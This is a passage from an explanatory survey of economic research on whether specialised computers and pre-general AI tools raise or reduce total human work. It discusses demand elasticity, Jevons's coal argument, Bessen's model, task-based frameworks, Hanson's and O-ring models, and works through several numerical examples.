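# Human work alongside specialised computers before general AI: effects on cost, usage and the human share of work

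## What the question is and how to measure it

Machines have taken over parts of human work since the Industrial Revolution, and computers have done the same with clerical and mental work since the mid-twentieth century. People usually did the rest of the job. Economists and computer scientists have long disagreed about how this division of work affects demand for human labour. A machine that does part of a job might leave people with less to do, or it might make the product so cheap and popular that people have as much work as before, or more. Artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the dispute because several leading AI companies now aim to build systems that would do the whole job. The dispute concerns the period before such systems exist, however long that lasts.

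### The argument and its two readings

In the optimistic case, a tool takes over the tasks within a job that it can do cheaply. Each unit of output, such as a medical scan read or a mile of freight moved, then costs less to produce, and competition leads producers to pass at least part of the saving on to buyers. Buyers use more of the output, sometimes for purposes that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Each extra unit still requires the tasks that the tool cannot do, so demand for the people who do them grows with usage. Their work may also become more valuable, because it is now scarce relative to the work the tool does.

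In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson uses air travel as an example. Jet engines greatly raised the number of passenger-miles one pilot could fly in an hour, which alone would have meant fewer pilots. But demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Brynjolfsson warns that the technologies now in development differ from the old ones, and that some companies have already built aircraft that fly without a pilot.

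Supporters often add that people stay involved even when a machine does all of the central task. Driverless vehicles are the usual example. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous driving as a system of humans and AI, in which operators monitor fleets, regulators set policy and human drivers share the road.

The claim that "humans remain in the loop" is true in the weak sense that the process still needs some people. The optimistic case needs a stronger claim, that the total amount of human work does not fall. Suppose a haulage firm replaces 1,000 drivers with driverless trucks and hires 20 people to advise the trucks remotely. The weak claim holds, but the strong one fails unless the firm's traffic grows about fiftyfold. Evidence that some people remain is easy to find in almost any automated system, but it does little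 to establish how many remain.

### Tools, tasks and jobs

A task is a single activity within a job, and most jobs combine many. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) treats tasks as the building blocks of work and acknowledges that their boundaries can be drawn broadly or narrowly. A specialised tool is a machine or program that does one task or a narrow set of them. General AI (AGI) is a system that can do essentially every task a person can do, at similar or lower cost. Some definitions are looser, such as OpenAI's, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference between "most" and "every" matters here because the optimistic case depends entirely on the work that machines leave for people.

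"Specialised" has become a matter of degree. A cash machine only ever does a few things, whereas a current AI model writes, translates, programs and answers customers' questions, though its makers did not build it for any one of these. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined thousands of real tasks across the US economy and found AI's abilities rising steadily, without sudden jumps. The argument still applies to such a model as long as a job contains some tasks that people do better or more cheaply. But the machine's purpose no longer determines which tasks those are, and their number can shrink from one year to the next.

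Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means a machine makes a person more productive at work they still do. Economists call a machine a complement if it raises the value of human work and a substitute if it replaces that work.

A single tool can both automate and augment human work. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the pulse oximeter, a small sensor that reads the oxygen level in a patient's blood. Before it existed, one person drew blood, a laboratory technician analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician gets the reading in moments. The device automated the laboratory step and augmented the medical technician, who can do something that used to take several specialists. For that one reading, it also took work away from the specialists. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that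 research aimed at automating one human task often augments people in their other tasks, and sometimes in their whole jobs. In their view, who gains and who loses depends more on whose tasks the machine takes over than on the fact of automation.

This makes statistics on "augmentation" hard to interpret. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic researchers sorted conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, by how people used it, and classed 57% as augmentation and 43% as automation. They added that users may rework an answer after leaving the chat, and that automating a simple task can strengthen the larger piece of work around it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure of 52% augmentation, up from 47% in 2025. All of these figures are shares of AI use and don't measure how much people work. A user who hands over a whole task may then work longer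 on the rest of the project, and one who collaborates closely with the model may finish in half the time.

### Counting the work

One identity keeps the matter straight:

total human work = usage × labour per unit

Usage is how much of the output people buy or use. Labour per unit is the number of human hours one unit takes. If people use 100 units and each takes 2 hours, the total is 200 hours. A tool that halves the hours per unit cuts the total to 100 hours if usage stays the same. Usage would have to double to keep the total at 200 hours.

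The more hours a tool saves, the more usage must grow to keep total work level, and the required growth rises steeply. A tool that saves 10% of the hours needs only 11% more usage, but one that saves 90% needs ten times the usage, and one that saves 99% needs a hundred times. At 100%, no increase is large enough. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a robot that installs electrical cabling in commercial buildings without help. They write that demand for cabling might soar as the price drops, but the work would no longer need electricians. The optimistic case can therefore hold in the early stages of automating a product and fail in the late ones, even if the customers and their appetite for the product stay the same.

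The arithmetic is the same whether hours fall through automation or augmentation. An electrician who swaps a manual wire stripper for an electric one still does the whole job, but each installation takes fewer hours. If customers order no more installations than before, there is less work for electricians. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore do not claim that such tools necessarily raise the demand for labour or its pay, although augmentation often does benefit workers.

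The identity is an accounting relation, so it does not predict how far usage will rise. That depends on how much of the saving reaches the price and how strongly buyers respond to it (the price elasticity of demand). The identity counts hours, so the number of people in work also depends on how long each of them works. It also covers only one product at a time. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Human work can therefore shrink in one product and hold up across the economy, though the people who made that product may still be worse off.

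The human share of work is distinct from the total and can be counted in several ways. In an extended version of the example above, each unit involves four tasks and 2 hours of human work at $30 an hour, plus $40 of other costs. A tool that costs $10 per unit then takes over one task, which had filled half the time, and usage doubles.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by people | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
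| Human hours per unit | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per unit | $100 | $80 |
| Wages as a share of cost | 60% | 37.5% |
| Units used | 100 | 200 |
| Total human hours | 200 | 200 |

People still do 75% of the tasks and work the same total hours, but the hours per unit have halved and wages have dropped from 60% of the cost to well under half. An optimist and a pessimist could each support their view with a correct figure from this table. The example also favours the optimist, because it assumes that usage doubles after a price cut of only a fifth.

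Task counts are the easiest measure to gather, but also the easiest to read too much into. Brynjolfsson notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist but is not very good at the other 26 tasks on the official list for that job, such as comforting a worried patient. The list does not show how many hours each task takes, so we can't tell from it what share of the work those 26 tasks make up. The same essay reports a 2018 analysis of 950 occupations, which found that machine learning could do at least some tasks in most occupations but every task in none. That is good support for the weak reading as of 2018, but it has little bearing on the strong one.

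The last measure is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Acemoglu and colleagues expect automation to lower labour's share of the value produced in the sector where it happens, whether wages there rise or fall. Tools that only speed up workers or machines at their existing tasks leave the share roughly unchanged, and technologies that create new tasks for people raise it. A drop in one activity hardly changes the national share, though drops across many activities have a noticeable effect. The labour share can also fall while total hours and wages both rise, if machine owners' income rises faster.

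### Where the idea comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: looking for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. One man's observations of himself are weak evidence, as he admitted, but they show that the share of tasks left to people can differ greatly from the share of hours. If a computer took over all this preparation, the scientist would still do all the work that looks like thinking, but it would take only 15% of the hours. Scientific output would have to grow to nearly seven times its previous level to fill the old working day.

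In 1960, Licklider expected the partnership between humans and computers to be temporary. He was willing to concede the distant future to "machines alone", after a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In some large computer systems of the time, the operators already mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". This is the weak reading of humans in the loop. Licklider thought it a failure of design and refused to call it symbiosis.

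Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave augmentation its first full treatment in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He studied a trained person together with tools, language and methods as one unit, and asked how to make the combination better at solving complex problems. His illustration is an architect at a screen whose computer "clerk" draws the hillside site, computes distances and works out when a window will throw glare onto the road. Engelbart also saw that one new tool changes the tasks around it. A writer whose machine copies passages of old drafts into new ones types less and also starts to compose differently, with more drafts and more complicated trains of thought. Some of the hours saved therefore go back into the product, and labour per unit falls by less than one would expect from the tool's speed. Engelbart was concerned with the power of the individual, so he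 did not consider how many architects clients would go on hiring.

Brynjolfsson's essay turned the idea into an argument about economics and power. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers can pass for a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people become substitutes for them, and workers lose their bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. The trap is that, without that power, workers have no way to improve their position. If machines instead extend what people can do, he argues, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

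He also thinks augmentation creates more value than replacement. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. But he thinks the incentives favour replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible, managers find it simpler to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign it, and the US taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

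Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds the underlying distinction "conceptually vague". He writes that one might say the nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator, but that this overlooks the several workers whose livelihoods it displaced. He also asks how anyone can know that the skills a machine augments today will not soon be obsolete. Brynjolfsson concedes part of this, granting that most technologies have elements of both and that the outcome depends on how people deploy them. The knitting frame example weakens the label more than it weakens the underlying worry about bargaining power. Only the people a process still needs have that power, so it matters a great deal how many of them there are. In the haulage example, the 20 remote advisers might drive a hard bargain with their employer, but the 1,000 former drivers could not.

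## Theory: when cheaper output means more human work

How many workers a process still needs depends on how much more people buy when its output gets cheaper. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a simple example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then a new tool lets each make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. If the lower price brings in orders for more than a hundred a day, the firm hires. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that because the same tool can lead to either result, the effect of AI on labour is a property of the economy and not of the technology.

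### The condition for a small saving

The price elasticity of demand, written e here, is the percentage rise in usage when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut brings 2% more usage. Let s be labour's share of the cost of one unit. Suppose that a tool saves only labour, that wages and the other costs of a unit stay fixed, and that competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. A 1% cut in labour per unit then has these effects:

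1. The cost of a unit falls by s × 1%, because only the labour part of it shrinks.
2. The price falls by the same percentage.
3. Usage rises by e × s × 1%.
4. Total human work, which is usage × labour per unit, changes by about (e × s − 1) × 1%.

Total work therefore rises only if

e × s > 1

If labour is the only cost, s equals 1 and the condition becomes e > 1. Popular accounts usually give this version, but its threshold is too low for any product with other costs. The elasticity has to exceed 2.5 where labour makes up 40% of the cost, and 5 where it makes up 20%.

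The product e × s also appears in standard labour economics. The "fundamental law of factor demand", as it is called in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), splits the effect of a wage change on hiring into two parts. One part comes from firms swapping between labour and other inputs. The other comes from the change in output, and equals labour's cost share times the elasticity of demand for the product. Swapping can move the threshold in either direction. Firms may use more labour in place of other inputs once each hour achieves more, which helps workers, but they may also meet the new orders with more machines. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second requirement to elastic demand, that technology must be a poor substitute for the people in the occupation.

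*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 points at 8, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. An elasticity above 1 therefore does not protect jobs in this model, and even very high elasticities only bring the losses close to zero. In the worst case, reduced hiring accounts for 13 lost jobs for every 8.6 lost through layoffs. The model includes frictions that the simple rule leaves out, so its figures do not establish the threshold for any real industry.

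### Why demand protects jobs less as automation nears completion

The rule e × s > 1 holds for small savings, but larger ones require a higher elasticity. Suppose a product costs $100 a unit, including $40 in wages, and the machine is free. If the elasticity stays constant as the price falls, usage grows by a factor of (old price ÷ new price)^e. Cutting labour per unit by 90% saves $36, so the price falls to $64. Usage must then rise tenfold to keep total human work unchanged. This requires (100 ÷ 64)^e = 10, or an elasticity of about 5.2.

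| Cut in labour per unit | New price | Usage needed to keep total work level | Elasticity needed | Labour's share of the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $96 | 1.1 times | 2.6 | 37.5% |
| 50% | $80 | 2 times | 3.1 | 25% |
| 90% | $64 | 10 times | 5.2 | 6% |
| 99% | $60.40 | 100 times | 9.1 | 0.7% |
| 100% | $60 | no amount is enough | none | 0% |

The price can never fall below $60, however good the tool becomes, because costs other than labour remain, such as fuel for a driverless truck. But as the tool removes more labour, the usage needed to maintain the same amount of human work grows without limit. Each round of automation also shrinks labour's share of the cost, so the next round lowers the price by less. Once the tool has removed 90% of the labour, wages are $4 out of $64, and a further small saving in labour raises total human work only if the elasticity of demand exceeds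 16.

Total human work can therefore rise at first and then fall, even if buyers respond to price in the same way throughout. Suppose the elasticity for this product stays at 4. When the tool has halved the labour in each unit, total human hours are 22% higher than at the start. When it has removed three quarters of the labour, they are only 4% higher, and at 90% they are 40% lower. Someone who surveyed the industry when the labour per unit had halved would find more people at work than before and might expect the trend to continue.

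These figures assume that the machine is free and the seller passes on all the savings. If the price falls by only a fraction f of the saved wages, a small saving increases total work only when e × s × f > 1. When half the saving is passed on, the elasticity needed in the example doubles from 2.5 to 5. For the 90% cut, a machine that costs $16 a unit leaves the price at $80, and the elasticity needed to keep total work level rises from 5.2 to about 10. If the machine costs as much as the wages it saves, the price doesn't fall, so buyers have no reason to buy more and total hours fall by the full 90%. The same can happen when a seller with little competition keeps the price unchanged.

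Some of the money paid for a machine goes to wages for the people who build it. But in 1893 the English economist Hobson argued that, for a given quantity of output, making and working the machines must take less labour than they displace, as long as that labour is paid no worse. Otherwise the machines would save nothing. Replacing the rest of the lost work therefore requires growth in usage.

The formula omits an effect in the workers' favour. Technology can make a product better, faster to deliver or easier to tailor to a customer, so usage may grow by more than the price cut alone would explain.

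### Jevons's coal

The idea that efficiency raises consumption goes back to *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book on Britain's coal supply by the British economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to hope, as many people then did, that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer. He reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tons burned in each, an identity of the same form as the one for human work. If furnaces need less coal, iron becomes cheaper, demand for it grows, and more furnaces are built, so total coal use can rise even though each furnace burns less.

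Jevons's main example was the steam engine, which had become at least ten times as efficient in less than a century while its use spread through mines, towns and factories. His figures for coal consumption came from Scottish iron. Ironmasters had cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. These figures do not show how much of that growth came from the saving in coal, since demand for iron could have risen for other reasons. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

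Writers on AI often extend Jevons's argument about coal to labour. Jevons himself used labour to support his argument about coal, as an example his readers already accepted. New machinery, he wrote, throws people out of work "for the moment", but demand for the cheaper products eventually widens employment. He added that the sewing machine had perhaps harmed no seamstress and had often raised seamstresses' wages, though he gave no figures.

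One weakness of the comparison is that a more efficient steam engine still burned coal, whereas a machine can replace the worker altogether. In the same chapter, Jevons expected better engines to increase coal use partly because "hand labour will be still further replaced by mechanical labour". Since coal took over work from people, computing power fits its role in a modern version at least as well as human labour does.

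Jevons's own figures on shipping illustrate the difference. One steamship with a crew of 21 carried as much coal to London in a year as sixteen sailing ships with a combined crew of 144. Sailing ships burned no coal, so any growth in steam traffic raised coal use. But traffic had to grow nearly sevenfold to employ as many sailors as before.

### Bessen's model: demand that runs out

Jevons gave no reason why demand should stop growing, yet most needs have a limit. The economist James Bessen of Boston University built a model around that limit to explain why employment in several manufacturing industries rose for decades and then fell, while productivity increased throughout. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with a competitive industry in which labour is the only cost. If a worker makes A yards of cloth an hour and earns a wage w, the price of a yard is

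p = w / A

and the labour needed to meet demand D(p) is

L = D(p) / A

Since s equals 1 here, better technology adds jobs when the elasticity is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1.

The model's main contribution is to explain where the elasticity comes from. Buyers have many uses for cloth and value them differently. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. At any price, they buy cloth for all the uses they value above that price. Bessen takes this idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people would find new uses for stone, such as paving roads, if it became cheaper.

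Suppose the uses would take a million yards in all, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. At a price of $8, buyers cover a fifth of the uses, the elasticity is 4 and spending is $1.6 million. At $5, they cover half, the elasticity is 1 and spending is $2.5 million. At $2, they cover four fifths, the elasticity is a quarter and spending is $1.6 million again. Because labour is the only cost, all of this spending goes to wages. If the wage is constant, employment therefore rises and then falls with spending as the price drops.

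Bessen proves that the pattern also holds for several other common distributions of value, including the bell curve. In each, demand is elastic above a certain price and inelastic below it. An industry whose price starts above that point and ends below it will gain jobs and then lose them. In the model, rising incomes also make more uses affordable, which can likewise move an industry from elastic towards inelastic demand.

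Fitted to American data, the model gives an elasticity for cotton cloth of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel the estimate falls from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Bessen describes the estimates as very rough, although the fitted curves follow actual demand closely. They also depend partly on the theory, because he assumed a distribution under which the elasticity always falls as the price falls. The data could therefore determine when the elasticity dropped below 1, but could not have shown it rising.

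In the model, faster technical progress creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but it also brings the price down sooner to the point where demand is no longer elastic. Bessen therefore limited his reasoning about AI to the next ten or twenty years. He wrote that demand for many financial and health services might be elastic now, but that AI could satisfy much of it by rapidly cutting their cost. Where machines completely replace the people in an occupation, demand for the product no longer affects employment in that occupation.

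Employment can switch from rising to falling either because buyers' demand becomes satiated or because labour's share of costs shrinks. Bessen's model leaves out the second reason because labour is its only cost. In an industry with other costs, employment can start to fall while demand for the product is still strong.

### From one industry to the whole economy

Losing jobs in one industry does not mean having fewer jobs overall. The most widely used framework for the larger question comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. It contains three effects:

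- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks from people, which lowers the demand for labour.
- **Productivity:** cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks they still do, in the same industry or in others.
- **Reinstatement:** new tasks appear in which people have an advantage, which raises the demand for labour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, conclude that automation may lower the demand for labour even as it raises productivity, whereas new tasks always raise that demand. They estimate each effect from US industry data and attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. They infer changes in task content from these data because no statistical agency counts the tasks that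 pass from people to machines. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study firms that adopt generative AI and similarly separate a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks of each type of worker.

The framework implies that mediocre machines may harm workers most. Suppose a person does a task for $10 a unit. A firm has reason to install a machine that does it for $9.50 or one that does it for $1. Either machine displaces the same hours, but the first saves only 50 cents to pass on to buyers while the second saves $9, so only the second can raise usage by much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines of the first kind "so-so" technologies. For these machines, f as used above is close to zero.

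Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, contrast self-checkout tills, which mostly move scanning from cashiers to customers, with car manufacturing in the early twentieth century. Mass production of cars brought large savings and many new design, technical and clerical tasks, and the industry's growth also created work in oil, steel, chemicals and retail. Acemoglu and Johnson also explain why higher productivity need not lead to hiring. Productivity is usually measured as average output per worker, which rises when a firm makes the same amount with fewer people. But a firm's decision to hire depends on how much one more worker would add, which automation can leave unchanged or reduce.

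### Whether the savings create jobs elsewhere

Optimists respond to evidence of lost work in a single industry by arguing that if people do not want more cloth, they will spend what they save on something else, which someone has to produce. They are right that the money will be spent elsewhere, but that spending may not replace the lost work.

If the industry that makes the $100 product sells a million units regardless of price, a free machine that removes 90% of the labour saves buyers $36 million and costs the industry's workers the same amount in wages. Buyers can then spend more elsewhere, but the displaced workers have to spend less, and the two changes roughly cancel out until those workers find other jobs. Re-employing them takes spending or investment beyond the buyers' saving. This may well come, because the economy can now produce more with the people it has, but it can take time.

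*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) builds a model around this lost spending. A firm that automates keeps what it saves on wages, while other firms bear much of the resulting loss of customers. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group. In the model, more productive AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be efficient, because firms also automate to take market share from one another. The paper does not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off on balance, and a model of this kind cannot show how large the gap would be in practice.

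The reply has more support over longer periods. Seamans (2026), in *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, draws on work by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons to argue that technology shocks should increase total employment, provided workers move from shrinking fields to growing ones. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, explains that growth tends to occur where demand rises with income. Richer households want more health care but not necessarily more cars or fridges, so jobs disappear in some sectors and regions and appear in others. A textile worker who loses a job gains nothing directly from a new nursing post in another city. Bessen, in *Automation and jobs*, therefore sees the main policy problem as the move to new industries and skills rather than mass unemployment.

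Evidence on wages also supports this. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the labour share in all twelve industrialised countries they studied is still above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay. The result assumes a competitive economy and does not show how many people would be employed.

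Industrial robots provide a less favourable test. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates that, in local labour markets in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If spending elsewhere had fully replaced the lost work, neither would have fallen. The estimates show that this replacement is not automatic, but they cover only one technology and do not show that automation reduces employment in general.

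The reply also depends on how much human labour goes into the other things people buy with their savings. When machines transformed weaving, households could spend their savings on many products that still took much human labour. A tool that works in accounting, translation, design and customer service at the same time lowers labour per unit in many of the industries where people might spend the money. The savings then support fewer hours of work, unless people spend them on services that still depend on human labour or on new tasks that the tool cannot do.

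## Theory: which tasks stay with people, and for how long

The tasks that stay with people are the ones they can do more cheaply than a machine, and that set changes as computing gets cheaper. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson modelled automation from the first jobs to nearly the last. He wanted to reconcile the record so far, in which machines have mostly raised demand for skilled labour, with the old prediction that they will eventually replace most of that labour.

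### Hanson's range of jobs

Hanson ranks every job in the economy by how large an advantage people have over computers. Either a person or a computer can do each job, and employers choose whichever costs less. Computers therefore do all the jobs below a certain point in the ranking, and people do all the jobs above it. As computing gets cheaper, that point moves up.

A computer replaces the person whose job it takes but helps workers in other jobs. Hanson assumes that all jobs complement one another, so doing one job better makes good work in every other job more valuable.

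Let b be the fraction of jobs that computers do, Y total output and H the number of workers. In competitive markets, two expressions for the wage hold at once:

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × Y / H

wage = a(b) × cost of using one computer

Here ρ is the fixed share of output that pays for all work, whether people or computers do it, and a(b) is the number of computers needed to match one person in the job at the border.

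Early on, b is small and wages grow almost as fast as output per person. If output per person doubles while the fraction of jobs left to people drops from 90% to 80%, the wage rises by 78%. If output per person doubles again much later, while that fraction drops from 10% to 2%, the wage falls by 60%.

The expression with a(b) ties pay to the price of computing. Wages can rise while computers get cheaper, as long as the border keeps moving into jobs where people have a much larger advantage. Once that advantage stops growing, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices. The one exception is that wages could keep rising if human advantage has no limit in the last few jobs.

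In this model, wages adjust until employers hire everyone, so total hours stay the same while pay collapses. Counting only hours would miss this change. In a variation where people choose their own hours, they work less once wages become negligible.

The change can be quick. In Hanson's example, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. The example assumes that people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of the ranking as at the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. The result follows from setting the two wage expressions equal. The human advantage at the border triples and the fraction of jobs left to people falls to a third, so cheaper computing and higher output must together offset a factor of nine. In four years, computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level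 and output per person slightly more than doubles, which gives a combined factor of about nine. The wage falls by roughly a quarter over the same period, despite the higher output.

Hanson's best-known numbers come from a simpler version, in which computers stay in a small part of the economy until they can suddenly replace people in any job. Steady growth is then

growth = (g_A + α × g_H + γ × g_C) / (1 − β − γ)

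where g_A is the growth of general technology (1% a year), g_H that of the population (1.5%) and g_C the rate at which computing gets cheaper (about 35%, which halves the price every two years). The shares of output that go to human labour, other capital and computers are α = 25%, β = 50% and γ = 2%. These values give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can stand in for people, labour's 25% moves over to computers, so γ becomes 27% and α becomes zero. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

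People might still want some services from other people, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. If such jobs keep labour's share at 5%, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise in step with output per person instead of falling with computer prices. If labour's share dropped from 25% to 5% overnight, wages would fall by four fifths and then recover in five to six years.

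Hanson called these parameter values conservative. He also cited his own projection, made with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. The rise and fall of wages in his model depends on the economy never creating new kinds of jobs, an omission he acknowledges, but not on the 2025 date or the 45%.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

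In Hanson's model the computer takes over a whole job, but in practice a machine usually takes over only some of a job's tasks. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, deals with work in which every step has to succeed. The qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the result however good the others are.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job. As Imas explains the model, a machine does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

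For example, a worker might have six hours for three tasks, where the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it and output is the product of the three qualities. With two hours for each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task at the same quality, 2, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Even a machine of quality 1, which does the task only half as well as the worker did, raises output to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9.

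| Machine quality | Output, one task automated | Output, two automated | Output, all three automated | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 36 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 45 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 54 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

The last column is the output of the best arrangement that includes the worker, minus the output of full automation. As the machine improves from quality 1 to quality 4, the worker becomes four times as valuable to the firm. At quality 6 the worker adds nothing, because the machine does the last task as well as a person who spends all six hours on it. At quality 7, keeping the worker would lower output from 343 to 294.

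Costs make the firm dismiss the worker sooner. At quality 5, letting the worker go reduces output by 25 units, but the firm will still do it if the wage exceeds the value of those units plus the cost of a third machine. Even before that point, the number of jobs depends on usage. At quality 2, one worker with machines produces as much as three did without them, so usage would have to triple to keep the same number of jobs.

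Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that a firm may need to automate several tasks together even when machines improve smoothly. They also argue that the exposure scores used in many forecasts overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because scores that add up tasks leave out the extra value of the ones that remain. Imas quotes the best-known of these scores, a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of 19%.

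Scores can also understate a job's risk of automation. Imas imagines a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, but it saves the entire wage if the task is the only one left. Jobs built around one or two core tasks, such as long-haul driving, are therefore at more risk than their scores suggest, and a management consultant's job may be at less. A reader commenting on Imas's essay points out that a varied job can become a narrow one as tools take over its tasks, and predicts that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable before suddenly losing that value.

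### Weak links and past growth

In the O-ring example, with two of the three tasks automated, output rises without limit as the machines improve, even though the worker's hours never change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a tighter dependence between tasks, which they call weak links. Formally, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, meaning that more of one task is a poor replacement for less of another.

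With three tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, total output Y depends on the output of each task as follows:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃

If each of the three tasks produces 3 units, total output is 1. Unlimited amounts of the first two tasks would raise it only to 3. If the people who used to do those two tasks all moved to the third and tripled its output, the total would reach 9, which is a large gain but still limited by human labour.

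Using this kind of model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that most American productivity growth came from moving more tasks from people to machines. For the private business sector, they estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain) up to 2023. In their accounts, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But improving machines only at the tasks they already did would have added little, because the tasks that people still did would have held output back.

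In their model, firms automate a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. A machine that is "so-so" in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense can therefore become worth having, but the worker it displaces loses the task immediately.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary, and the 87% figure needs some caution. They had no official count of automated tasks, so they obtained the dates by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". They also had to assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first.

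In a simulated economy where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

Weak links, the tasks that hold output back, support the claim that some people will remain essential for a long time. They also support the stronger claim, that as many people as before will have well-paid work, but only if displaced workers can move into those tasks.

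### Close to full automation

Even when everyone can move to the remaining tasks, those tasks can become crowded. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but find that wages can collapse even while some tasks remain that no machine can do.

Suppose production involves eleven equally important tasks, and the economy has 100 machines and 10 workers. A machine does an automated task as well as a worker would. When machines do five of the tasks, each of those has 20 machines, while the other six have fewer than two workers each, so human labour is scarce and well paid. When machines do ten tasks, each has 10 machines, and all 10 workers do the last one. One more worker is then worth no more than one more machine, and if automation goes further, people return to tasks they had left and compete with machines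 there.

In general, with K machines and L workers, labour stops being scarce when the automated fraction of tasks reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

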